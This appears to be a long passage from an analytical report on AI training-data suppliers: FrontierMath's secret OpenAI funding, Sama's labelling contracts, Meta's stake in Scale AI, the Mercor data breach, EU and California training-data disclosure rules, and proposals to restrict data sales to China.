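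In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. The difference is not statistically significant, but a held-out set this small could reveal blatant cheating and still easily miss a modest advantage. The model's true score on the problems OpenAI had solutions for could be anywhere from about 25 points higher to 5 points lower than on the others. Even if Epoch AI had withheld half of the 290 solutions, the margin of error would have been nearly 12 points.

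The comparison is also reliable only if the two groups of problems are equally hard. In Tier 4 the hidden problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage on the problems OpenAI has access to. Epoch AI could check this with models from companies that have seen neither group. If a Google model also scored 30 points higher on the hidden problems, OpenAI's access would not explain the gap.

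### Did the data suffer?

There is little evidence that secrecy made Sama's labels worse. No published figures show how accurate they were, and OpenAI used them in its filter. The clearest loss was in the amount of work delivered, because the contracts ended eight months early. If OpenAI never opened the images, as it says, they were wasted.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

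Telling the mathematicians about OpenAI would have done little to prevent these errors, because the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on who pays for it. Keeping the problems private may have made errors harder to find, since outsiders could not check the answers. But SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were public, and many of them were also broken. Other faults came from gaps in the problem writers' knowledge of mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never seen.

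OpenAI's secrecy about paying for the mathematics test did more damage to trust in the scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access has reduced confidence in the results of OpenAI's models. Lost trust matters more for a test than for training data. A developer can measure whether a training set improves its model, whatever anyone else thinks of the data, but a public test is useful only if people believe the results.

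### Who paid for the secrecy, and which clauses would have helped

The people doing the work lost the most in both cases. Sama's labellers had to read the material and then lost income when the work stopped. The mathematicians lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI. Some commenters on the LessWrong post thought contributors had meant to help the public recognise dangerous AI systems and would not have wanted to give a developer a tool for building them. Other contributors may have accepted less money because they thought they were working for a nonprofit. The complaint about consent is fair even if OpenAI never misused the problems.

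These suspicions also suggest why a supplier might prefer to say nothing. If 10 of 60 mathematicians had refused to work for OpenAI, Epoch AI would have had to replace them or make a narrower test. There is no evidence that Epoch AI kept quiet for this reason, and poor coordination between the staff who negotiated the contract and those who recruited mathematicians could also explain its silence.

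A list of prohibited content would probably have prevented the dispute over Sama's images without revealing anything about OpenAI's models, since "do not collect illegal images" applies to any project. In Sama's account, the trouble began with instructions that arrived after the agreement, so the contract would also have had to require approval for any new category of content. That approval should come from someone outside the sales team. The trial was worth less than $800, which helps explain why nobody thought it needed a lawyer, but it ended contracts worth about 250 times as much.

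The people reading the text needed limits on exposure and a right to refuse passages without losing pay, protections a content clause would not have provided. OpenAI also needed a way to check that Sama respected both. Workers take a risk when they complain publicly about this kind of work. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports that Meta ended a contract with Sama about two months after workers described having to watch private recordings from its smart glasses. Former labellers on the OpenAI project have asked Kenya's parliament for stronger protections, according to AI Incident Database's *Employees of Sama*.

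For FrontierMath, the most useful contract clause would have let Epoch AI tell each mathematician, in confidence and before they started, that OpenAI was paying and could see the solutions. The mathematicians were already signing confidentiality agreements, so OpenAI could still have kept its role out of the news until it announced o3. A written restriction on use would also have helped, if it covered choosing between model versions as well as training. The held-out set should have been ready before OpenAI received its copy, so that Epoch AI could check the first announced score.

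Epoch AI has since changed its terms and promises to tell all contributors about industry funding and access before they take part, and to name a test's funders whenever it releases one. It also intends to keep ownership of new tests and give all AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging any company that wants to use them. Equal access would remove one developer's advantage but could also let every developer practise on the same problems.

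One of its newer projects largely avoids this difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can check any proposed solution. Because the problems have no known answers to leak, a developer that works on them in advance can raise its score only by solving them.

OpenAI is still a customer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects for 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a program for checking solutions to the unsolved problems. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the test's scores, also notes beside them that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

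## Scale AI and Mercor: why developers tell suppliers so little

OpenAI hid its role in FrontierMath until it announced o3. Developers keep most other orders secret for much longer, partly because their suppliers also work for rivals.

Like the instructions for contractors, an order can show where a model is weak and what the developer considers a good answer. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) says that a developer whose model keeps making mistakes in one type of contract analysis may ask experts for new tasks and scoring criteria for that type. The order's deadline suggests how soon the developer needs the improvement.

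A rival could save a lot of money by learning which data improved a developer's model. Suppose a developer tries ten kinds of legal data at $2 million each and finds that only one helps. A rival that learns which one can spend $2 million instead of $20 million, even if it never sees the developer's data.

A supplier can pass lessons from one developer to another without being dishonest. A manager who has seen one developer reorder the same kind of data four times will naturally suggest it to the next customer. Mercor advertises that it learns from its customers. In announcing the company's November 2026 investment, Foody wrote, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He meant developers and ordinary companies, but lessons could pass between two rival developers in the same way. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's customers also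 include Chinese developers, who Foody says account for less than 1% of revenue.

A developer behind its rivals may welcome a supplier that has learned from the leaders. The leaders have more to lose, so they have the most reason to tell suppliers little.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. According to Fortune (2025), the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its previous value. The shares carried no voting rights, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left with a few colleagues to work on AI at Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

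Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, Google, Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report that cites five people familiar with the matter. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's reported revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI wanted to leave. Customers often showed Scale their own data and unreleased products, so Meta's competitors feared that Meta could now learn their research priorities.

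Just after the announcement, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company would keep working with Scale. Within a week, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. The spokesperson said OpenAI had started reducing its orders before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide.

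OpenAI's departure is therefore weak evidence that developers fear leaks. Google's departure is stronger evidence because, although Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year, Reuters' sources said Meta's investment led it to try to move all its key contracts.

Scale tried to reassure its customers. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and that Scale would continue to store each customer's data separately. Wang would take no part in daily operations, and Scale's rules provided for directors to withdraw from matters in which they had a conflict of interest. In a public letter, Droege called Scale "unequivocally, an independent company". He repeated in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses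 Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta would get no preferential access.

These measures protect customers' files better than they protect the information Wang already has. He won't hear about a rival's next order if he withdraws from the discussion, but he was chief executive while Scale filled many earlier ones. He might know, for example, that two customers paid for a certain kind of data and never ordered it again. He still has a duty to keep such information confidential, but Scale's customers would have trouble finding out whether it influenced a decision at Meta. Nobody has published evidence that Meta learned a rival's secrets this way.

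Scale's competitors had reason to encourage the worry. Turing's chief executive told Reuters that neutrality was now "essential", and Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight. By September 2025, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege was describing Scale as moving beyond data labelling into AI applications, especially for governments. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that Scale still had some data contracts, but that former Scale employees held leadership positions in Meta's superintelligence group.

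A neutral supplier may not stay neutral. Nvidia is an important customer of Mercor, according to 周. EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026) lists it among the investors in Mercor's November 2026 funding round. A small shareholder without a board seat would learn far less about Mercor's customers than Wang knew about Scale's. Still, Mercor's other customers have good reason to ask what information Nvidia receives.

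### The Mercor breach

Meta owned nearly half of Scale but still depended on other suppliers. By early 2026 it was a customer of Mercor, and a security breach there put Meta's own plans at risk.

In late March 2026, hackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The group first attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. It then published two altered versions of the library, which were available for about 40 minutes. The altered versions sent the hackers passwords and access keys from computers that installed them.

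Mercor has confirmed only some of the reported details of the breach. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Mercor was "one of thousands of companies" affected, had acted promptly to contain the problem and brought in outside investigators. Mercor did not answer specific questions about what the hackers claimed to have taken.

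Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the four-terabyte figure, though two days earlier The Next Web had presented it as a finding by Mercor.

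The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, also breaks the stolen data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. If this is right, more than 70% of the stolen data was recordings and documents about people who worked or had applied to work for Mercor. That is serious for them, but the volume of data is a poor measure of what the developers lost, since a developer's complete instructions for a project could fit in less than one megabyte. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have exposed some customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

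Meta indefinitely suspended all its work with Mercor while it investigated a data breach, according to two people cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets at Risk* (2026). Other large developers were also reconsidering their work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data. Google was reportedly assessing the damage, and Anthropic did not comment publicly.

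茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Meta had still not resumed its work with Mercor in July. Contractors had also filed at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary.

Mercor nevertheless kept growing. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million a month for the first half of 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July, as did 周 in September. The November investment valued Mercor at twice its value before the breach.

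The other developers may have stayed because they couldn't quickly replace Mercor, or because they had told it so little that the breach did them little harm. In the second case, their secrecy worked. Mercor's growth is consistent with both explanations.

### Can outsiders infer plans from purchases?

Someone who never sees a developer's data may still learn something from what the developer buys. In the 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer, Sean Cai said that Anthropic spent heavily on cybersecurity data from new suppliers in January and on biology data in March and April. Two to three months later, he said, the company released related products, including its Mythos model and life sciences tools.

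This is one observer's inference. AI Engineer points out in its notes on the talk that Cai did not show that the purchases led to the products, and that Anthropic had first announced its life-sciences offering earlier than his account might suggest. Cai also mentioned only two successful predictions and did not say how often a developer buys data in a field and then releases nothing. If a developer would release something related within three months anyway in half the fields where it buys data, two predictions would both come true by chance a quarter of the time.

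Anthropic's interest in biology was hardly a secret by March either, since Kourabi and Patel had written in early January that it was increasing its work in the field. This makes Cai's prediction less impressive, but shows how quickly news of a developer's priorities can spread through the trade. A rival that hears of a new priority three months early has time to order similar data. It would probably gain more from knowing which tasks helped the model, and a supplier can partly infer this from repeat orders.

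### When disclosure is worth the risk

A developer has to weigh better data against the damage a leak could do. Suppose telling the supplier where the developer's model fails would make the data worth $1 million more, but a rival learning the same thing would cost the developer $20 million. Telling the supplier is worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a leak by less than 5 percentage points.

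Suppose the developer estimates a 1% chance of a leak through hackers, 1% through a sale of the supplier and 1% through the supplier's work for rivals. The expected loss is then about $600,000, which is low enough that the developer should explain the order. If a rival buys 49% of the supplier and the developer raises its estimate of the total risk to 10%, the expected loss rises to $2 million. Explaining the order is then no longer worthwhile, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.

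The risk also depends on how many people the developer tells. If each of the roughly 5,000 contractors on Mercor's Instagram project had a 0.1% chance of passing Meta's plan to a rival, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one would do so. With ten specialists, the chance would be about 1%. A developer might therefore sensibly explain a small project to everyone working on it, but share the details of a large one only with the supplier's managers.

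Developers have a strong reason to keep test results secret but only a weak one to hide a model's intended audience. The damage would be greatest if a rival learned how often an unreleased model fails at certain tasks or which data purchases improved it. A rival would gain little from learning that the model's users are patients rather than doctors, which may be obvious from the product, but knowing this could change every answer a contractor writes.

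Many secrets also lose their value with time. After releasing a model, a developer could tell the supplier which of its tasks had helped. This feedback would come too late for the original order, but it could improve the next one, and rivals could test the released model anyway.

Developers may still be more secretive than is good for them. When a supplier leaks, journalists report it and someone has to explain why the supplier knew so much, but nobody may notice if secrecy makes data 20% less useful, because the developer never sees the data it would otherwise have received.

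### The economics of a shared supplier

Economists have studied the same problem in other industries. *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms* (Baccara, 2005) models companies that invest in technology to cut their costs. Each company also needs a routine task done, such as accounting. It can do the task itself or hire a specialist contractor, which then learns the company's technology. The contractor may sell this knowledge to other companies or let some of it leak by accident.

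The outcome depends on how well contractors can prevent accidental leaks:

| Contractors' control over what they learn | What companies do | Is the information for sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All of them invest in technology and outsource the task | No |
| Partial | Companies that invested hire the same contractor | Yes, from a single contractor |
| None | Under certain conditions, advanced companies do the task themselves and the others outsource it | No |

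Companies worried about leaks still choose the same contractor because competition between sellers makes information cheap. Suppose a technology is worth $10 million to one rival and $4 million, $3 million and $2 million to three others. A single seller earns the most by charging $10 million, so only one rival buys. If two contractors know the technology, they undercut each other until the price is close to zero and all four rivals can afford it. The company that developed the technology would rather have one rival get it than all four.

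If contractors have complete control, no company wants to wait and buy the technology later, because it knows the only seller would charge the full value. Every company therefore develops its own, which leaves no buyers. In the version published in 2007, Baccara compares partial control to management consulting, where firms combine what they learn from their clients and sell it as "best practices".

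Data suppliers probably belong in the same category. They can restrict access to files, but employees change jobs and hackers sometimes get in. Baccara's result might help explain why a few suppliers have most of the revenue, but not why developers use as many as 20 to 30 suppliers each. Developers may worry more about quality than about leaks, or they may need more data than one supplier can make.

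AI developers hire suppliers and tell them very little, which the model also doesn't allow for. In the model, a contractor that does the task automatically learns the client's technology, so a company can keep its technology secret only by not outsourcing. Withholding information lets even the most advanced developers outsource, but the data they get is less suitable.

Evidence from other industries supports the idea that companies keep sensitive work in-house. Baccara cites a study by Azoulay, who found that drug companies were more likely to outsource the coordination of clinical trials that mainly involved collecting data, and to give trials that required more specialised knowledge to their own teams. 周 describes a similar division in AI, in which the developer's researchers are closely involved in setting training goals, important tests and data standards, while suppliers recruit experts,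 produce tasks and manage quality. This protects the most valuable information, but the people who make the data don't get the information that would help them most.

### How developers can protect their plans

Developers have several ways to limit leaks, and some of them let suppliers know more.

| Response | What it protects | What can still leak | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting orders among suppliers | The overall plan | Each supplier's part | Often worse, because each supplier knows less |
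| Buying exclusive rights to the data | The delivered files | What the supplier learned while making them | None |
| Hiring a supplier that works for no rival | Plans, while the supplier remains independent | Anything it knows if a rival buys it or hackers get in | Better, if the developer explains more |
| Doing the work in-house | Plans, from suppliers and their owners | What departing employees know | Better, if the developer can hire the right experts |
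| Using a supplier only for recruitment | Tasks and results, from the supplier | What the experts remember | Better, if the developer can manage the work |
| Tighter security | Stored files, from hackers | What the supplier's staff know | None, if contractors can still see what they need |

Splitting orders among suppliers protects a developer less than it seems to. It can hide how the developer combines different kinds of data, but it gives more people a chance to notice which kinds it wants. If each of 20 suppliers independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. One leak hardly matters if a rival needs all 20 parts to understand the plan, but even an order for 50 cybersecurity tasks shows that the developer is interested in cybersecurity.

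Exclusive rights to the files may not stop a supplier from using the same idea for another customer. An exclusive relationship also keeps the supplier from working for rivals. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and gives them exclusive contracts, sometimes with advice on building environments. Advising a company is safer when it can't work for a rival. However, such a company depends on one customer, and a rival could still buy it later.

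Confidentiality is one reason for developers to make more data themselves. Foody told Reuters in June 2025 that many wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure. Another reason is to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins. OpenAI already has its own platform, Feather, for contractors' work, according to Kourabi and Patel.

An in-house team can see exactly where the model fails, so it can make better data without revealing those failures to an outside company. Information can still leak, however. In April 2026, Meta began recording in detail how its employees worked on their computers to improve its AI. It paused the project in June after the data became visible throughout the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). The exposure harmed the employees' privacy more than Meta's competitive position.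 A bigger limitation of in-house teams is that no developer can employ specialists in every field.

周 describes a compromise that Mercor offers. The developer keeps control of its data, uses its own software and can work directly with the experts, while Mercor finds, screens and manages them. Mercor would know, for example, that a developer had hired 30 tax lawyers, but it would not need to see their tasks or the model's results. A breach at Mercor would still expose the lawyers' personal details, but not work that Mercor had never stored. The developer could also tell the lawyers what the work is for without telling a company that serves its rivals. But the developer would have to check the work itself, and the lawyers might later work for another developer.

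Better security can also help without making the data worse. On some Mercor projects, the software that tracks contractors' hours regularly takes screenshots. A screenshot taken while a doctor writes a rubric is also a copy of the developer's scoring criteria, and the OECD's summary lists screenshots among the material exposed in the breach. If Mercor deleted the screenshots after paying the doctor, hackers would have less to steal.

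## Disclosure laws and proposed limits on sales: what suppliers must be told or must ask

Few suppliers can make a developer explain an order, but a law could require an explanation. The European Union and California already require developers to publish information about their training data. Both laws mainly serve the public, including writers and photographers who want to know whether a model was trained on their work, but suppliers can also read what developers publish.

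Suppose a supplier sold OpenAI 1,000 accounting tasks between July and September 2026. It would like to know whether OpenAI used them, for which model, whether for training or testing, and whether they helped.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content by the day of its release in the EU. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models released before then have until August 2027.

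Developers have to fill in a form that the Commission published in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but how much detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Archives licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
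| Other private datasets from third parties | The names of the main datasets if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| Output of AI models, including output that a supplier generated | The names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise some information about them |
| Human labels and other data made to order | A description in the developer's own words |
| Data used only for testing | Nothing |

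The Commission asks for less detail about private data than about public datasets and scraped websites because it wants to protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to reveal how they mix their data or select it to make a model more capable. The Commission reasons that rights holders who license their archives already know about the agreements because they signed them. This makes sense for a news agency that wants to know whether a developer has its articles. A supplier of tasks, though, knows what it sold but not what happened to it afterwards.

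The Commission also recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask whether a particular website's content was used to train a model. The recommendation is voluntary and applies only to scraped websites. A similar arrangement for suppliers would let the accounting company ask OpenAI whether it trained on the company's tasks, and a yes or no would reveal little to OpenAI's rivals.

### Looking for 1,000 tasks

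OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. If the supplier made its tasks to order, they belong in the category for human labels and similar data, which OpenAI describes in two sentences. OpenAI writes that "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve" on many kinds of tasks, and gives the example of experienced professionals who helped create data about real office work. Accounting fits that description, but the supplier can't tell from it whether OpenAI used the tasks or discarded them.

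If the tasks came from a ready-made dataset, they belong under private datasets from third parties. OpenAI names no dataset in that category and mentions only "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

The size figures don't help either. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 1,000 accounting tasks came with 10,000 tokens of documents and instructions, together they would make up at most a millionth of that.

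The dates are slightly more useful. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for collecting training data, so a supplier that delivered everything in September could conclude that its tasks did not train the first version of GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI says only that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August, which doesn't rule out later data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, criticises Anthropic for a similar phrase. OpenAI also applies its description of the data to all later releases of the model, and the September tasks could have helped to train one of those.

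A developer that trains its model further on data its summary doesn't cover must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it significantly. A thousand more tasks of a kind that OpenAI has already described in general terms would hardly do that. If the summary doesn't mention a supplier's tasks, the supplier can't tell whether OpenAI discarded them or kept them as a test, because OpenAI doesn't have to mention tests.

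### Enforcement in Europe

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

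Many developers had published little or nothing by then. At the start of August, AIAL had found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. Its later list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries and 46 models without one. AIAL gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has more than a C+ for either. The French start-up Pleias received an A+ for both, so the form allows far more detail than the large developers give. But Pleias builds its models from open data and has fewer secrets of suppliers to protect.

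Stricter enforcement would help rights holders more than suppliers. The AI Office does not check whether a model has learned from a particular work, so it would not look for 1,000 accounting tasks either. Anyone can complain to the office about a suspected breach, according to 高雅's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, which could presumably include a supplier's staff. They could report that a developer had left purchased data out of its summary, but not that it had withheld the data's purpose from its supplier, which the AI Act allows.

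### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*), has a wider list of topics but results in shorter documents. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantially changed version of one. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies.

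Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics that a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it first used them, and what the data does for the system. The last topic is the closest either law comes to covering intended use.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its generative AI systems in fewer than 350 words. It lists third-party partners and "human trainers" among the data sources, and gives the data's purpose as helping the systems "better understand human language and the world". It gives the start of data collection as about 2018 and notes that collection continues. The accounting supplier would learn less from this than from the EU summary, which at least concerns one model and has a recent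 date.

Other developers have also kept to generalities. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad, with no details of particular datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares what policymakers want from such summaries with nutrition labels, which give shoppers clear information about food. A summary of that kind would help people who use a model, but a supplier could not use it to find out which models were trained on its data.

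AB 2013 protects trade secrets mainly by requiring only a high-level summary. Elon Musk's company xAI considers this too little protection and has sued to stop California from enforcing the law. It argues that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property. xAI says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

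In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. LawAI, a research institute, thinks xAI's arguments would also cast doubt on other AI disclosure laws in California and New York.

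xAI's worry would be reasonable if the law required entries such as "1,000 accounting tasks, bought in August". But OpenAI's summary gives rivals almost nothing, and it has been able to keep its systems on the market. How much more California can demand is still unclear, and one of the appeal judges asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its law against unfair competition.

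### Does any rule require developers to tell suppliers the intended use?

Neither AB 2013 nor Article 53's public summary requires a developer to tell its suppliers anything directly. The AI Act makes developers give technical information to customers that build products on their models, but no similar requirement covers the companies that make the data.

European data protection law comes closer to requiring that suppliers be told what their work is for. When one company handles personal data on behalf of another, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a contract that states the purpose of the work. If OpenAI sent a supplier real users' conversations to label, the contract would have to include a purpose. A phrase such as "to improve our models" might be enough, but it would not tell the supplier which model or which stage of training. The rule would not cover the accounting supplier's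 tasks if they used only invented companies and people.

Voluntary standards address some of the same issues. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several large developers, publishes guidance for companies that hire data workers through suppliers. It recommends fair pay, a trial before the full order, tested instructions and a way for workers to ask questions. It also has a template developers can use to publish how they work with suppliers. These practices could improve the data, since a contractor who can ask questions may find out who the model's users are. But the guidance is mainly about working conditions, so a developer could follow most of it without revealing its training plans.

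The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies from many industries, has designed a standard label for datasets. It records where the data came from, how it was produced and what the buyer may do with it. It also has an entry for the data's intended use. The supplier fills in that entry, so the buyer learns what the data is suitable for, but the supplier still doesn't know what the buyer plans to do with it. The label would be more useful to suppliers if the two sides completed that entry together before the work began. For the accounting tasks, a one-line entry such as "reinforcement learning, for a model that helps small businesses" could prevent several mistakes that come from guessing.

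A supplier that wants to know more still has to negotiate for it in the contract. Epoch AI's promise to tell contributors who is funding a test goes further than any of these standards, but it applies only to Epoch AI's own projects.

### American suppliers and Chinese developers

The debate about selling training data to China could lead to a different kind of rule, which would require suppliers to ask questions. The debate grew in August 2026, when Forbes published the estimate that Chinese developers spend $500 million a year with American suppliers.

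That figure is uncertain. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says Forbes got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Huxiu puts China's budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million. Both figures could be right if Forbes also counted simpler work, and EconoTimes notes that the estimate covers a broad category of data services.

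Mercor earned about 2% of its revenue from Chinese developers in the second quarter of 2026. At its June revenue rate, that would be about $40 million a year, while Foody's figure of less than 1% would make it under $20 million. AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If the $500 million total is correct, Surge AI, Turing and others must sell several times as much to China as Mercor and AfterQuery combined.

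Some of these customers were open about what they wanted. Tencent, for example, had a list ready for American suppliers that included data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

American critics want to limit the trade. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants suppliers to give up their Chinese customers if they also want government contracts. To comply, a supplier would mostly need to know who its customers are. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, makes the milder proposal that the US export-control agency monitor the industry, including foreign investment in American suppliers. According to Куликова, the founders of Scale AI and Micro1, another supplier, criticised Mercor for selling to China, while Foody denied that Mercor was helping anyone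 copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. These critics may be sincere, but as competitors they would also benefit if Mercor lost customers.

### What a supplier would have to ask

Dagher's proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, is the most detailed. It builds on a Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, that prohibits or restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China. That rule excludes data that isn't about individuals, so it doesn't cover most RL environments or expert-written tasks. Dagher wants the president to declare the supply of these environments and tasks to China a national emergency and have the department write a new rule to cover them.

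The proposed rule would ban sales to Chinese developers on a government list. For every other customer, the supplier would have to establish who really owns the company and what it will train with the data. A supplier that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable. The rule would apply to data that suppliers make to a customer's specification, but not to datasets that anyone can download.

Suppose a new company in Singapore orders 1,000 accounting tasks. The supplier would have to trace the company's owners, perhaps through several holding companies, and ask which model the tasks are for and whether anyone else will receive them. It would also have to watch for signs that the customer's answers were false, such as a request to adjust the difficulty to the latest model from a listed developer, or payment by an unrelated company. If it saw such a sign, it would have to ask more questions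 or refuse the order.

Sales to other suppliers would be harder to check. If Mercor bought the tasks for one of its customers, the original supplier would need to know that customer's identity, which Mercor might have promised to keep secret.

American developers would have to answer too, because the checks would apply to every buyer that isn't on the list. A rule designed to keep data away from China could therefore force OpenAI to tell its suppliers something about intended use, though perhaps not much. An answer such as "our own general-purpose models" would probably satisfy a regulator who only wanted to confirm that the data wasn't going to China. The supplier would still not know how capable the model was or how OpenAI would train it.

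The rule would need to cover tests as well as training, because a customer could buy tasks as a test and later train on them.

### Objections

Data is much easier to copy than a computer chip. A customer that passed its ownership check could send 1,000 tasks to Beijing in a few seconds without the supplier being able to notice. Dagher accepts that some data would get through, but points out that the United States restricts chip exports to China even though some chips are smuggled in. He also argues that checking customers is practical because suppliers have only a handful, all well known. This argument is convincing for direct sales to companies such as Tencent, but less so for sales through intermediaries, which could appear as soon as the ban took effect.

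Dagher hopes whistleblowers would help enforce the limits. Under existing American law, people who report violations can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties, and the large suppliers have tens of thousands of contractors who might report them. But contractors like Katya, who don't know who the customer is, can't report that it is Chinese. Rewards would work better with suppliers' sales staff and managers, but there are far fewer of them and they have more to lose if their company loses a customer.

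A ban would also achieve less if Chinese developers could buy similar data at home. Dagher considers China's data industry underdeveloped and cites Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. The industry has grown quickly since then. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a Chinese supplier less than a year old, was negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, reportedly with Alibaba as the main investor. Huxiu puts the Chinese boom only six months to a year behind the American one. A ban might speed it up by sending Chinese developers' money to local suppliers. But investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence of quality, and Huxiu's reports of padded orders suggest that good data would remain hard to find for some time. Chinese developers would probably pay more for worse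 data at first, which is all Dagher claims a ban needs to achieve.

They could also get data without buying it. After the breach at Mercor, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argued that America's advantage in specialised data was disappearing fast. Asking buyers about their ownership would not prevent theft. Dagher himself mentions that Chinese developers collect the output of American models, which can replace some expert-written answers, though not a working environment with a reliable grader.

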